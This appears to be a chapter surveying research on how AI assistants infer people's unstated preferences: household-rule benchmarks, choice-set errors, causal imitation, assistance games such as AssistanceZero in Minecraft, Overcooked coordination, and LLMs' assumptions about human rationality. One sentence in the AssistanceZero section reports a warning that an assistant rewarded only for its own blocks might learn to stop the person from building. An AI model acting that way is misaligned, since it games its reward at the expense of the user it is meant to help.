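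| | Gemini, choices | GPT-5.5, choices | Gemini, order | GPT-5.5, order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans directly | 8.7 | 6.1 | 24.5 | 21.9 |
| States the inferred rule first | 4.3 | 2.4 | 12.6 | 12.5 |
| Receives the correct rule | 0.2 | 0.1 | 10.2 | 9.8 |

Both models planned almost perfectly for choices when they had the correct rule, so nearly all of their remaining errors came from inferring the rule. For order, GPT-5.5 made 12.5 errors per plan after stating a rule itself and still made 9.8 when the researchers supplied the correct one, so most of the remaining difficulty was in planning. The language models carried out the literal request more than 95% of the time, so misunderstood instructions do not explain the gap.

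Models made roughly half as many errors when they stated the rule before planning. After demonstrations in which someone washed fruit before cutting it, Gemini often skipped the washing when it planned directly. It was much more likely to include that step if it first wrote down that the user goes to the sink before using the knife. Some of this improvement came from looking for a rule at all, since the prompt for direct planning did not mention preferences. Plans improved substantially when Xu and colleagues told models to infer the preference without writing it down. Writing it down helped further, and would also let a user correct the rule before the robot acts on it.

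The demonstrations mattered much more for rules about order than for rules about choices. Without them, GPT-5.5's accuracy in naming the correct rule fell from 78% to 19% for order, but only from 92% to 82% for choices, presumably because many people store food in similar places. Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in unstated requirements for written work.

Video was harder to learn from than written records. Gemini, working from video, identified 68% of the order rules when the new task took place in the same room as the demonstrations, but only 52% when the room changed. GPT-5.5, working from text, fell from 87% to 78% with the same change. Xu and colleagues suggest that models working from video partly learn what the room looks like instead of the person's habit.

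The benchmark is easier than a real home in at least two ways. The researchers wrote the rules, so every simulated person has a definite preference that fits in a sentence. They also gave the model the three relevant demonstrations, which a household robot would have to find among months of other activity.

### Options the person never considered

A robot may also be wrong about which options a person considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) call these options the choice set in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches their eye, and doesn't notice a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging and high prices.

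Some mistakes about the choice set do much more damage than others. Suppose a shop sells packets at £2, £4 and £6, and the shopper wants to pay as little as possible. The robot starts with equal probabilities that the shopper wants low prices or high prices. It uses the Boltzmann formula with β set to 1 and each pound of difference worth 1 point.

| Packets the shopper noticed | Packets the robot assumes they noticed | Purchase | Probability of "wants low prices" | Probability with the right choice set | Average loss in Freedman and colleagues' tests |
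|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £2, £4, £6 | £2, £4 | £2 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| £2, £4 | £2, £4, £6 | £2 | 0.98 | 0.88 | −0.04 |
| £4, £6 | £2, £4, £6 | £4 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| £4, £6 | £2, £4 | £4 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 2.06 |

In the top two rows, the shopper notices the best packet and buys it. The robot is too cautious in one row and too confident in the other, but it draws the right conclusion in both. Although a single error can still do harm, Freedman and colleagues prove that such errors cancel out on average if the person would choose the same thing from either set and the robot is equally likely to mistake either set for the other.

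In the bottom two rows, only the robot knows about the best packet. In the third row, the robot sees that the shopper took neither the cheapest packet nor the most expensive, so it learns nothing. In the last row, the robot also does not know that the shopper rejected the £6 packet. The purchase therefore looks like the most expensive option available, and the robot wrongly infers that the shopper wants high prices.

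The last column shows how much reward a simulated robot lost, compared with one that knew the right choice set, after learning from demonstrated paths across grids containing lava. Each type of error had a median loss of zero, so most mistakes did not change what the robot did. The average of 2.06 reflects a few large losses, the worst of which was 24.7. Freedman and colleagues also tested cases where the robot's assumed choice set and the person's real one only partly overlapped but both contained the best option, and the average loss was close to zero.

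They suggest that designers should err towards assuming a large choice set. In their peanut example, adding the £6 packet to the robot's list stops it from drawing the wrong conclusion, though it then draws none. But the example also shows a limit to this advice. If the shopper noticed only the £4 packet, the purchase is no evidence of how much they want to pay, yet a robot that adds the £2 packet to the list becomes 88% sure that they want to pay more. When a person may have seen only one option, it is safer to ask what they saw. If the person chooses something that is not on the robot's list, the robot can at least tell without help that the list is wrong.

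### Steps the person thinks are inevitable

People also leave steps out of instructions because they expect those steps to happen anyway. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026) describes a tourist who asks an assistant for a route to an art museum. The tourist doesn't know that the city has a metro, and expects to walk through the city centre, which they want to see. The assistant knows that some roads are closed, so it sends them by metro. The tourist reaches the museum but misses the city centre.

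In the tourist's mental map, the city centre is a bottleneck state, meaning every route to the goal passes through it. An implicit subgoal is a bottleneck that the person also wants to visit but doesn't mention, because they believe any successful plan will include it. The hidden prior is the person's false belief about the available routes, which leads them to leave out part of what they want.

The assistant starts with a set of maps that the person might have in mind and looks for the bottlenecks in each. To test a place, it sets a penalty for passing through it that is larger than the reward for reaching the goal, then calculates the best route. If that route still has a positive value, it reaches the goal without passing through the place, so the place is not a bottleneck. All the bottlenecks it finds become candidate subgoals.

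If one plan can include every candidate, the assistant follows it and asks nothing. Otherwise it asks about candidates that no plan can include, then chooses further questions to minimise the expected number of questions. It stops when one plan covers everything the person might still want, or when it knows that no plan can.

Suppose the candidates are a bridge, the city centre and the port. The bridge is closed, and the assistant can route the tourist through the centre or the port, but not both. It asks about the bridge first. If the tourist wants to cross it, no plan will work, and the assistant can explain the problem. If not, it asks about the centre. If the tourist does not care about the centre, the assistant can send them through the port without asking about the port. It needs to ask a third question, about the port, only if the tourist wants to see the centre.

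If each candidate has an even chance of being a subgoal, this takes 1.75 questions on average. Starting with the centre would take 2.25, because the assistant would usually still have to ask about the bridge. Tulli and colleagues prove that beginning with the unreachable candidates is always optimal.

In simulated mazes of 64 squares, the strategy needed an average of 3.2 questions, compared with 11.6 for asking about every bottleneck. On a map of four connected rooms, both methods needed 3.2. Preparing the candidates also took more than five minutes even on these tiny maps, so the method would need approximations to work in a real city.

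Tulli and colleagues also showed 54 people two robots, one that asked about everything and one that asked a single question. When choosing which to buy, 68.5% picked the robot that asked a single question. That is a modest majority, given that the other robot asked 22 questions in the museum scenario.

The method assumes that people answer correctly, and the study gives some reason to doubt this. Participants' answers matched the best way of doing the task only 68% of the time, and 86% answered one question about a station wrongly. Tulli and colleagues take these errors as evidence that users' assumptions differ from the robot's. The errors may also mean that a person whose mental map is wrong will sometimes misunderstand a question based on the robot's map. The method also finds only places that the person believes are unavoidable. If the tourist expected to pass a market on most routes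 but not all, the assistant would never consider the market.

### Acting on information the learner does not have

A demonstrator can also leave out information without realising it. In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) consider a system that learns to drive from drone footage of a motorway. The drivers respond to the tail lights of the car in front, but the footage doesn't show those lights. In a simplified version, the traffic and the tail light each have two states, and the driver should accelerate only when they match. From the footage, drivers seem to accelerate half the time in either traffic state. A system that copies these frequencies perfectly, as behaviour cloning tries to do, makes the right choice only half the time, even though the drivers it copied are always right.

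Copying can still work if the learner has the same information in another form. In *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022), a driver reacts to car horns that a learner without a microphone cannot hear. With cameras facing in every direction, the learner can see what makes other drivers honk and can match the driver's performance. Without the side cameras, it does no better than chance. For a single decision, Zhang and colleagues prove that imitation is guaranteed to be possible exactly when the learner can observe facts that together account for every link between the action and the outcome except the action's own effect.

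A learner may pick up a false cue when it lacks information the demonstrator uses. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) simulated a four-legged robot crossing a maze in the wind. The demonstrator, itself a trained program, had the robot's true heading, while the learner had only a compass that the wind disturbed. An eastward gust would push the compass needle east and also lead the demonstrator to turn right, so the learner would come to turn right whenever the compass pointed east. When the wind changed, the learner steered the robot into walls.

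After the wind changed, all four ordinary imitation methods failed every time in both the medium and the large maze, where the demonstrator succeeded 88% and 56% of the time. Versions of the same methods that ignored the compass succeeded 74–91% of the time in the medium maze and 7–59% in the large one. When the wind was the same as in the demonstrations, the ordinary methods did about as well as these versions, and sometimes better, so testing under those conditions would not have revealed the problem. The successful versions ignored the compass because the researchers had given them a diagram of what influences what, which a home robot would rarely have.

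The remedy depends on whether the demonstrator can see the cause that is hidden from the learner. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) separates causes that the demonstrator can observe from those that nobody can. The learner can sometimes infer the first kind from earlier events. For example, if the car in front has been slowing down, its brake lights are probably on. The second kind is noise in the demonstrations, and the learner should avoid copying its effects.

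Language models can make a related mistake because they learn from text by people who knew things they didn't write down. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) gives the example of an expert who trades shares on private information. When the expert buys, the purchase is evidence that the price will rise. A model that has learned this pattern may imitate the purchase and then predict a profit, even though its own purchase isn't based on any information. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) calls this a self-delusion, in which a model treats its own actions as evidence about the world.

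Current robots still learn from false cues. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists driving systems that learn that a stopped car stays stopped, and general-purpose robots that respond to the camera angle instead of the instruction. It notes that each problem has so far needed its own fix, and that the general remedy, asking the demonstrator for the right action as the robot works, is expensive. That remedy would not be enough in the motorway example, because the system still could not see the tail lights. It would also have to find out what the driver was looking at.

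## A Minecraft assistant that does not know what its partner is building

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that a person demonstrating a task acts as if no robot were watching. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this is a poor way to teach. Someone who makes coffee efficiently never shows the robot where the spare coffee is, or what to do if the pot stays on the hotplate too long. A person who wanted the robot to learn would show it these things, and the robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does. Their model of joint work, the assistance game, allows for both teaching and asking questions. In 2025, a group at the same university used it to train an assistant that helps people build houses in Minecraft without being shown the plans.

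### One reward function that only the person knows

An assistance game has two players, a person (H) and an assistant (R). It consists of

- a set of states s that the world can be in;
- a set of actions for each player, aᴴ and aᴿ;
- a rule T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) that gives the probability of each next state;
- a set of possible goals θ, and a reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) that depends on the goal;
- a prior P₀(s, θ) over starting states and goals, which both players know;
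- a discount factor γ.

The game starts with a random draw of a state and a goal from P₀, and only the person sees the goal. At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions and observe what the other did. They receive the same reward, and both try to maximise

expected sum over steps t of γᵗ × R(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ; θ)

The assistant's objective is always to get the person what they want. If it learns that the person wants coffee, it tries to bring them coffee rather than get coffee for itself.

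Because the reward is shared, designers don't have to add a separate incentive for teaching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with an example in which a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot initially treats every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The person goes first and can make two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples.

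| What the person makes | Value | What the robot then makes | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.00 |

Someone working alone would do better to make two staples, but doing so here leads the robot to infer a strong preference for staples. Making one of each instead loses the person 0.02 points but gains 4.1 from the robot's better-informed choice. The two options are equally good when 92(1 − θ) = 51, which gives θ = 41/92, or about 0.45. The person should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, whereas someone who ignored the robot would do so only at 0.5. The example shows that an expert demonstration is not always the best way to teach, even when the robot expects one.

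Simulations of a robot learning to move around a grid gave the same result. Demonstrators who considered what the robot would infer visited several rewarding areas instead of going straight to the best one, and the robot did better afterwards. This worked best when the robot assumed that the person made a moderate number of random errors. A robot that expects perfect choices cannot tell apart reward functions that lead to the same path, and one that expects purely random choices learns nothing.

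The shared reward also gives the assistant a reason to wait or ask. Suppose each correct block in a wall earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1 point, and the assistant is 60% sure that the wall needs another row of ten. Building the row immediately earns 10 × 0.6 − 10 × 0.4 = 2 points on average. If the assistant first waits to see whether the person starts the row, they can expect 10 × 0.6 = 6 points, minus a penalty for the delay. Asking also earns them 6 points on average, minus a penalty for interrupting the person. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies this reasoning to language-model assistants, with goals written in ordinary language and a penalty for both players' actions subtracted from the value of the result.

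### Treating the person as part of the environment

Solving the game fully means finding the best possible pair of policies. This is extremely hard in most games where two players have private information, because each has to allow for everything the other may have seen. In an assistance game, only the goal is private. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the problem therefore reduces to a POMDP whose hidden states each combine a world state and a goal. The assistant only needs to track the current state and the probability it assigns to each goal. But the solution assumes that the players can agree on their policies in advance, which the researchers acknowledge is infeasible with real people.

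A common simplification is to fix the person's policy, πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ), and look for the assistant's best response to it. The person is then part of the assistant's environment, so the assistant faces a POMDP in which the goal is hidden and the person's actions are evidence about it. After each of these actions, the assistant updates its probabilities for the possible goals by Bayes' rule, using the person's policy as the likelihood.

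*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that what the assistant learns from an action depends on the person's whole policy, including what they would have done with other goals. When someone makes two staples, a robot infers that θ is below 0.5 if it expects an ordinary expert, but below 0.45 if it expects a teacher. If the person was not trying to teach and θ is really 0.49, the robot that expected a teacher has ruled out the correct value.

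### A building game with 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals

Before 2025, researchers had tested assistance games mostly in small grid worlds with fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced a much larger test in a simplified version of Minecraft. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each of which is empty or holds one of nine kinds of block. A player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. This gives over 20,000 possible actions, counting every location and block type, though few are valid at any moment.

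The goal is a house from a collection that volunteers had built in Minecraft. The person sees it as a transparent blueprint, and the assistant does not see it at all. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, so the assistant cannot keep a list of them with a probability for each, as the food truck models did. The players cannot talk, so the assistant has to learn from what the person builds. The reward for each step is

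(blocks still to change before the step) − (blocks still to change after it)

A correct block therefore earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1. Some jobs, such as digging the foundation, require little knowledge of the house, while adding the final decorations requires a lot.

The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that makes actions more likely if higher rewards follow them. PPO easily learned to build a house when it could see the plans. When it could not, the assistant built 0.0% of the house on average. An untrained assistant places most blocks wrongly, so it first learns that placing or breaking blocks loses points and that doing nothing is safer. It could do better by learning to predict the house, but a sensible guess sometimes loses points too, and the shared reward also depends on the person's actions. PPO has to learn both prediction and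 building from this noisy reward.

Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks and adding a training signal for choosing the right kind of block raised its share to 7.2%. But the first change means the two players no longer have the same reward. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant might learn to stop the person from building so that it can earn the reward itself.

### Separating prediction from action

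AssistanceZero is based on AlphaZero, the program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by combining a neural network with a tree search. The search tries out sequences of moves in simulation, which requires knowing what each move leads to. An assistant does not know this, because the next state depends on what the person does and the reward depends on the hidden house. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore gave the network four outputs:

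- a policy, which suggests promising actions for the assistant;
- a value, which estimates the total future reward;
- a goal prediction, which gives the probability of each kind of block at every location in the finished house;
- a prediction of the person's next action.

At each simulated step, the search picks an action for the assistant and draws an action for the person from the network's prediction. It then computes the resulting state and estimates the reward by averaging over the predicted houses. If the network gives a location an 80% chance of being stone and a 20% chance of being empty, the expected reward for placing stone there is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points. After many simulations, the assistant takes an action that the search favoured.

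Training then adjusts each output towards its own target. The policy moves towards the search's choices, and the value towards the rewards that followed. The goal and action predictions move towards the real house and the person's real actions, which the training program has access to but the assistant does not. Every location in the house therefore provides training data for prediction, whether or not the assistant built anything there.

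The goal prediction tended to fit the most recent houses too closely, so the researchers penalised sudden changes in it. Without this penalty, the share of the house that the assistant built fell from 25% to 18% in a smaller test. Without a memory of earlier steps, that share fell to about zero.

The table shows the results on houses that were not in the training set, with a simulated person who had learned to build by imitating people.

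| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO with extra training signals | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The pair completed more of the house while the simulated person did about a fifth less work. After training, AssistanceZero did equally well using its policy alone, without search, so its advantage over PPO does not come from extra computation during the game.

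### Which model of the person to train with

These results depend on a simulated person, and an assistant that works well with the simulation may not work well with real people. Laidlaw and colleagues used recordings of five people in 18 building sessions to compare eight models of a human player. In half the sessions, an experienced player helped without seeing the plans. The table shows one model of each type. Prediction error is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's real action, so lower is better.

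| Model of the person | Prediction error | House completed after 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 12.23 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning with search (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation with search (piKL) | 1.98 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

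The PPO model approximates Boltzmann rationality, the assumption behind most of the methods in earlier sections. It builds more than twice as much in five minutes as people do and predicts their actions very badly. Pure imitation predicts individual actions best but builds too slowly, because its small errors accumulate. The piKL method uses imitation to propose likely actions and a search to favour those that make progress. It predicts nearly as well as pure imitation and builds at about the speed of a person.

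The researchers then trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested it with all of them. The piKL models produced the best assistants and the two reinforcement-learning models the worst. For the final version, they used a piKL model based on all 18 sessions. The assistant reduced this simulated partner's building actions from 245 to 179.

### Sixteen real players

Sixteen people then built houses with the final version. Each built one house five times, first for practice and then in four conditions: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human assistant, and with a baseline assistant that had learned by imitation. The order of the conditions varied between participants to balance out the effects of learning. Participants did not know which assistant was which.

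| Assistant | Average helpfulness out of 5 | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation baseline | 1.7 | 1.4 to 2.0 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | 2.7 to 3.5 |
| Expert human | 4.0 | 3.5 to 4.5 |

People needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05, one-sided). The study had so few participants that this is modest evidence that the assistant saves effort, but the difference in ratings between the two AI assistants is large.

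Laidlaw and colleagues modeled the baseline on how companies train language models. It first learned to predict actions in 10,000 simulated building sessions, then learned to imitate the expert assistant in the recordings. Only nine recorded sessions included that assistant, far fewer examples than a language model learns from. The researchers also left out the later stage in which people compare a model's answers, because it is hard to judge whether a single step to the left was helpful. The study therefore shows that planning around a hidden goal can work much better than imitation when examples are scarce, but it provides little evidence about how an assistance game would compare with the full training of a modern chatbot.

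Participants were especially impressed by how the assistant responded to corrections. In one case, it had built the walls too high, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant broke the rest.

Bayes' rule explains why a single correction can be enough. Suppose the assistant was 60% sure that the wall needed an extra row of ten blocks, and built it. A player who wants the row would break one of its blocks only by accident, say 1% of the time, while a player who doesn't want it might do so 20% of the time. When the player breaks a block, the probability that the row is unwanted rises from 0.4 to

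0.4 × 0.2 / (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.01) = 0.93

The other nine blocks are then probably wrong too, because the top of a wall is usually level. AssistanceZero's network learned to infer this without a programmed rule. It learned from the training houses which blocks tend to go together, and from the simulated person what it means when a player breaks a block.

### Partners who are not copies of the assistant

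Earlier experiments with *Overcooked*, a cooking game, had already shown how much the model of the partner matters. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simplified version in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and serve it on a plate as many times as they can. Both cooks know the goal, but each has to infer how the other plans to reach it, such as which pot they will use or which way round the counter they will walk.

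Programs had become very strong at competitive games through self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself. Carroll and colleagues explain why this works less well in cooperative games. In their examples, the agent plans for the other player to make the best move. When an opponent makes a mistake instead, the agent gets 7 points rather than the 3 it expected, but when a partner makes a mistake, it gets 1 rather than 8.

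The researchers trained some agents with copies of themselves or with a population of similar agents. They also recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens, and trained other agents with a model that imitated the players in half of these games. The self-trained agents scored very well with each other but much worse with a simulated person based on the other half of the games.

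Sixty people then each played with one type of agent. Those whose partner had trained with the model of people scored significantly higher overall. The advantage was smaller than in simulation, probably because people adapt. The self-trained agents tended to stick to one direction round a ring-shaped kitchen and kept colliding with their human partners until the people gave way. In another kitchen, they used only one of the two pots and waited beside it while the person filled the other.

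A model of people can also do harm if the agent relies too heavily on its exact predictions. One planner used an imitation model to choose its moves and got stuck in loops with the simulated person, even though the model and the simulated person were both built from recordings of the same game. Earlier sections described this kind of misspecification. The agents trained by reinforcement learning coped better with the same mismatch.

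### Adapting to someone new

Carroll and colleagues thought it unlikely that the agents trained with a model of people had benefited simply from a wider variety of situations, but suggested that self-play might work better if one agent trained in many different kitchens. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied both the kitchens and the partners, without using any human data in training.

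They first trained several agents by self-play in randomly generated kitchens and saved copies from early, middle and late in training to represent different skill levels. A new agent then practised with these copies as partners in varied kitchens. It also learned to predict the game's next state, which requires anticipating what the partner will do.

Seventy-three people played with this agent and five others in two kitchens that were new to it. It achieved the highest average score, although four of the other agents had trained in those kitchens. People also rated it the most adaptable and the least frustrating.

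The agent had learned to estimate its partner's skill. A simple classifier given the agent's internal state could predict better than chance whether a simulated partner came from early, middle or late in training. Its estimates for human players loosely matched the experience they reported. In one situation, the agent puts its onion in the nearest pot if its partner is skilled, since the partner will probably help fill it. If the partner is unskilled, the agent tends to walk to a pot that needs only one more onion, so that at least one soup gets made.

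These results weaken the case that an agent must learn from recordings of people, at least in a game with a known goal. They don't show that it could infer an unusual preference, because all its training partners were trying to maximise the same score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a player who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup, even though it takes more steps. An agent that had practised only with partners who made onion soup spoiled the player's plan. The paper recommends training with partners who have varied preferences, even when those preferences lower the score.

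Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, do this by giving each training partner slightly different random rewards. They group partners that play well together and train a specialist agent for each group. During a game, neural networks predict what the new partner intends to do next, such as picking up an onion, and the system uses these predictions to choose a specialist. This method matched or beat a single general agent in six of seven kitchens, and its advantage grew with the number of training partners. But all the test partners were simulated, and the method depends on a list of possible intentions the researchers wrote in advance.

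### Goals that nobody listed in advance

An assistance game also needs a set of possible goals and a prior over them. In Minecraft, the collection of houses supplied both. AssistanceZero can represent the goal of building a house nobody has built before, but not the goal of digging a tunnel beyond the grid or just having company. For most everyday tasks, designers could not write down a complete set of goals.

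In *Open-Universe Assistance Games*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) let the set of goals grow during the conversation. A shopper may begin with "buy cake ingredients", then change it to a vanilla cake for 12 people and add a rule against dairy. In their version of the game, the state includes this changing set, and the reward is the number of active goals the assistant satisfies.

The GOOD method uses a language model to propose sets of goals after each round of conversation and remove those that no longer seem likely. In one version, the language model also compares pairs of goal sets and judges which better fits the conversation. The program keeps a running estimate of how often each set wins, and acts on a set once the estimate is at least 85% and precise enough. Three clear wins in a row are enough. Because the estimate measures how a set compares with the others, not the probability that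 the shopper has those goals, the program can act on a mediocre guess if the alternatives are worse.

Ma and colleagues tested this version with simulated users, and people rated the results. Average scores were 75% for grocery shopping and 63% for a simulated household robot, up from 65% and 44% for an assistant that used the same small language model and the full conversation but did not track goals. The robot tasks also took 14 minutes instead of 4. These models date from 2025, and a current one may track goals well enough without the extra steps. An explicit list would still let a user see and correct what the assistant has inferred.

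The method reduces the need to know the goals in advance, but it can miss a goal that the user never mentions and the language model never generates. It also lacks the guarantee, available with a fixed set of goals, that Bayes' rule will eventually make the true goal the most probable if the model of the person is right and their actions distinguish that goal from the others.

### People who do not respond as the model expects

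AssistanceZero's formal model assumes that the person follows a fixed policy, which depends only on the state and the goal. It leaves out what the person thinks the assistant has understood, which would require second-order theory of mind, and how the person changes as they get used to the assistant. In practice, Laidlaw and colleagues gave their imitation models a memory of earlier steps, which improved predictions of people's actions. They also included sessions with a human assistant, so the models could learn some of how people behave when they have help. This only partly addresses the problem, because people may treat an AI assistant differently from how they treat an experienced human player.

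Another precaution is to test an assistant with users who differ from its model of them. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* does this by giving the assistant a model that differs from the simulated user in the test. This makes the test more realistic, though a real user may differ from both.

If a person does not follow advice reliably, even correct advice can do harm. Dieckow and Murena (2026), in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, give an example with two routes. The left route is worth 0.5 points. The right route leads to a second choice, where one option is worth 1 point and the other loses 1. A user on their own goes left and gets 0.5. The best plan is to go right and then choose correctly, so an assistant that assumes the user will follow its advice recommends going right. Suppose the user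 accepts each suggestion with probability α, and otherwise goes left at the start or picks at random at the second choice. Their average result is

(1 − α) × 0.5 + α²

This is 0.74 if α is 0.8, so the advice helps, but 0.44 if α is 0.3, which is worse than having no assistant. An assistant that knows α is 0.3 should recommend the left route. Dieckow and Murena's method estimates how the user responds to suggestions as they work together. In a simulated navigation task, when users accepted few suggestions, it did much better than always suggesting the best action. The most damaging error in their tests was greatly overestimating how often the user would accept.

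### The cost of solving the game

Because exact planning in a POMDP is intractable, AssistanceZero uses a neural network to approximate the solution, with no guarantee of finding a good one. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) provides guarantees for a version in which a person and an assistant play repeatedly and both learn. The person sees something relevant about the situation, and the assistant sees only the person's actions. The paper's algorithms run in reasonable time and eventually achieve, on average, at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the reward that the best pair of policies would earn. The paper also proves that guaranteeing a larger fraction is computationally intractable.

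This limit is for the worst case, and particular tasks may be much easier. The result also partly answers the objection that the two players cannot agree on their policies in advance, because each can learn separately. But the person must also learn by a suitable algorithm, and designers cannot choose how people learn.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) avoids much of this burden by not inferring a goal. It trains a coding assistant to write only text that a language model predicts with high confidence, and to stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. In Minecraft, such an assistant might dig the foundation, which nearly every house needs, but it would leave the player to build an unusual roof alone. AssistanceZero, by contrast, can infer the shape of a roof from the player's first few blocks and finish it while they build something else.

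## Language models that expect people to choose rationally

The assistants in earlier sections used a model of the person that their designers had chosen or trained for the purpose. A language model's assumptions about how people choose come from its training, so researchers have to test the model to discover them. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked five models to predict which of two gambles people would choose, and to infer what somebody likes from a choice they had made.

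### A sure $3,000 or a chance of $4,000

Suppose someone can choose between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000. The gamble's expected value, which is the sum of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, is 0.8 × $4,000 + 0.2 × $0 = $3,200. Most people take the sure $3,000, even though the gamble is worth $200 more on average.

An assistant that assumes people maximise expected value would predict the opposite. If the person takes the $3,000, the assistant might infer that they think the chance of winning is below 75%, the point at which the two options have equal expected value, and correct a misunderstanding they don't have. It might also treat the choice as a random error, but random error can't explain why most people choose this way. If the values in the Boltzmann formula are expected dollar amounts, the formula gives the gamble a probability of at least one half for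 any β of zero or above.

The assistant could instead assume that each extra dollar matters less than the one before. If a sum is worth its square root, the sure $3,000 is worth 54.8 and the gamble only 0.8 × 63.2 = 50.6. This fits the example, but people's attitudes to risk also depend on how the options are described. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, quote two questions that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked in 1979. In one, people have just received $1,000 and choose between a further $500 and a 50% chance of a further $1,000. Most take the $500. In the other, they have received $2,000 and choose between losing $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Most take the gamble. Counting the money already received, both questions offer a choice between a certain $1,500 and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. An assistant that saw only one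 answer would conclude that the person is cautious or enjoys risk, when the wording had affected their choice.

### Predicting real choices

Liu and colleagues took their gambles from choices13k, a dataset of about 13,000 problems, each answered by at least 15 people. For 9,831 of these problems, they asked each model to predict what a participant would choose. The table shows the results when the models reasoned step by step before answering.

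| | Correlation with expected-value choice | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| People's real choices | 0.48 | – |

GPT-4o predicted that people would choose the option with the higher expected value in about 97% of problems, but most people chose that option in only about 74%. The 0.48 seems to be based on which option most people chose, and the 0.61 on the share of people who chose each one, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

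When the models answered without reasoning first, their predictions followed expected value less closely, but most matched people's choices no better. GPT-4-Turbo's predictions had a correlation of 0.60 with people's choices. An analysis of its answers suggested that it sometimes ignored the probabilities and gave every outcome equal weight. In the example above, it would then value the gamble at $2,000 and correctly predict that people take the $3,000, but for the wrong reason.

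The results were similar when Liu and colleagues asked the models what proportion of people would choose each option, or told them to choose for themselves. When asked to predict what monkeys would choose, GPT-4o predicted less rational choices than it had for people, and these were closer to what people had actually chosen. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models may overestimate people's rationality partly because writers and editors remove mistakes from training text before publication.

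### Inferring preferences from choices

The second task came from a 2017 psychology experiment. Participants saw 47 choices another person had made between groups of sweets, and ranked them by how strongly each one suggested that the person liked a particular sweet, X. Someone who takes X over sweet A probably likes X, and probably likes it more if they could have had both A and B instead. In a second version, the items were electric shocks. Taking one shock instead of two is weak evidence of which shock a person minds least, because nearly everyone would prefer fewer.

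Liu and colleagues had the language models compare the choices in 1,081 pairs and turned the results into a ranking. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's ranking correlated with people's at 0.97 for sweets and 0.87 for shocks. People's rankings correlated at 0.98 for sweets and 0.93 for shocks with the better of two models that, as in inverse planning, assume nearly rational choice and apply Bayes' rule. For shocks, GPT-4o was closer to people than to either rational model (0.87 against at most 0.74), so it may also share some of people's shortcuts.

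So both people and the models assume that others choose rationally. The gambling results show that this assumption can be badly wrong. Users may not notice when an assistant makes this mistake, because its explanation of a colleague's behaviour will sound sensible to someone who makes the same mistake. Developers who train models on people's ratings may even reinforce the assumption. Liu and colleagues suggest that such ratings may reflect what people expect of others, and propose training separate models to match human expectations and human behaviour.

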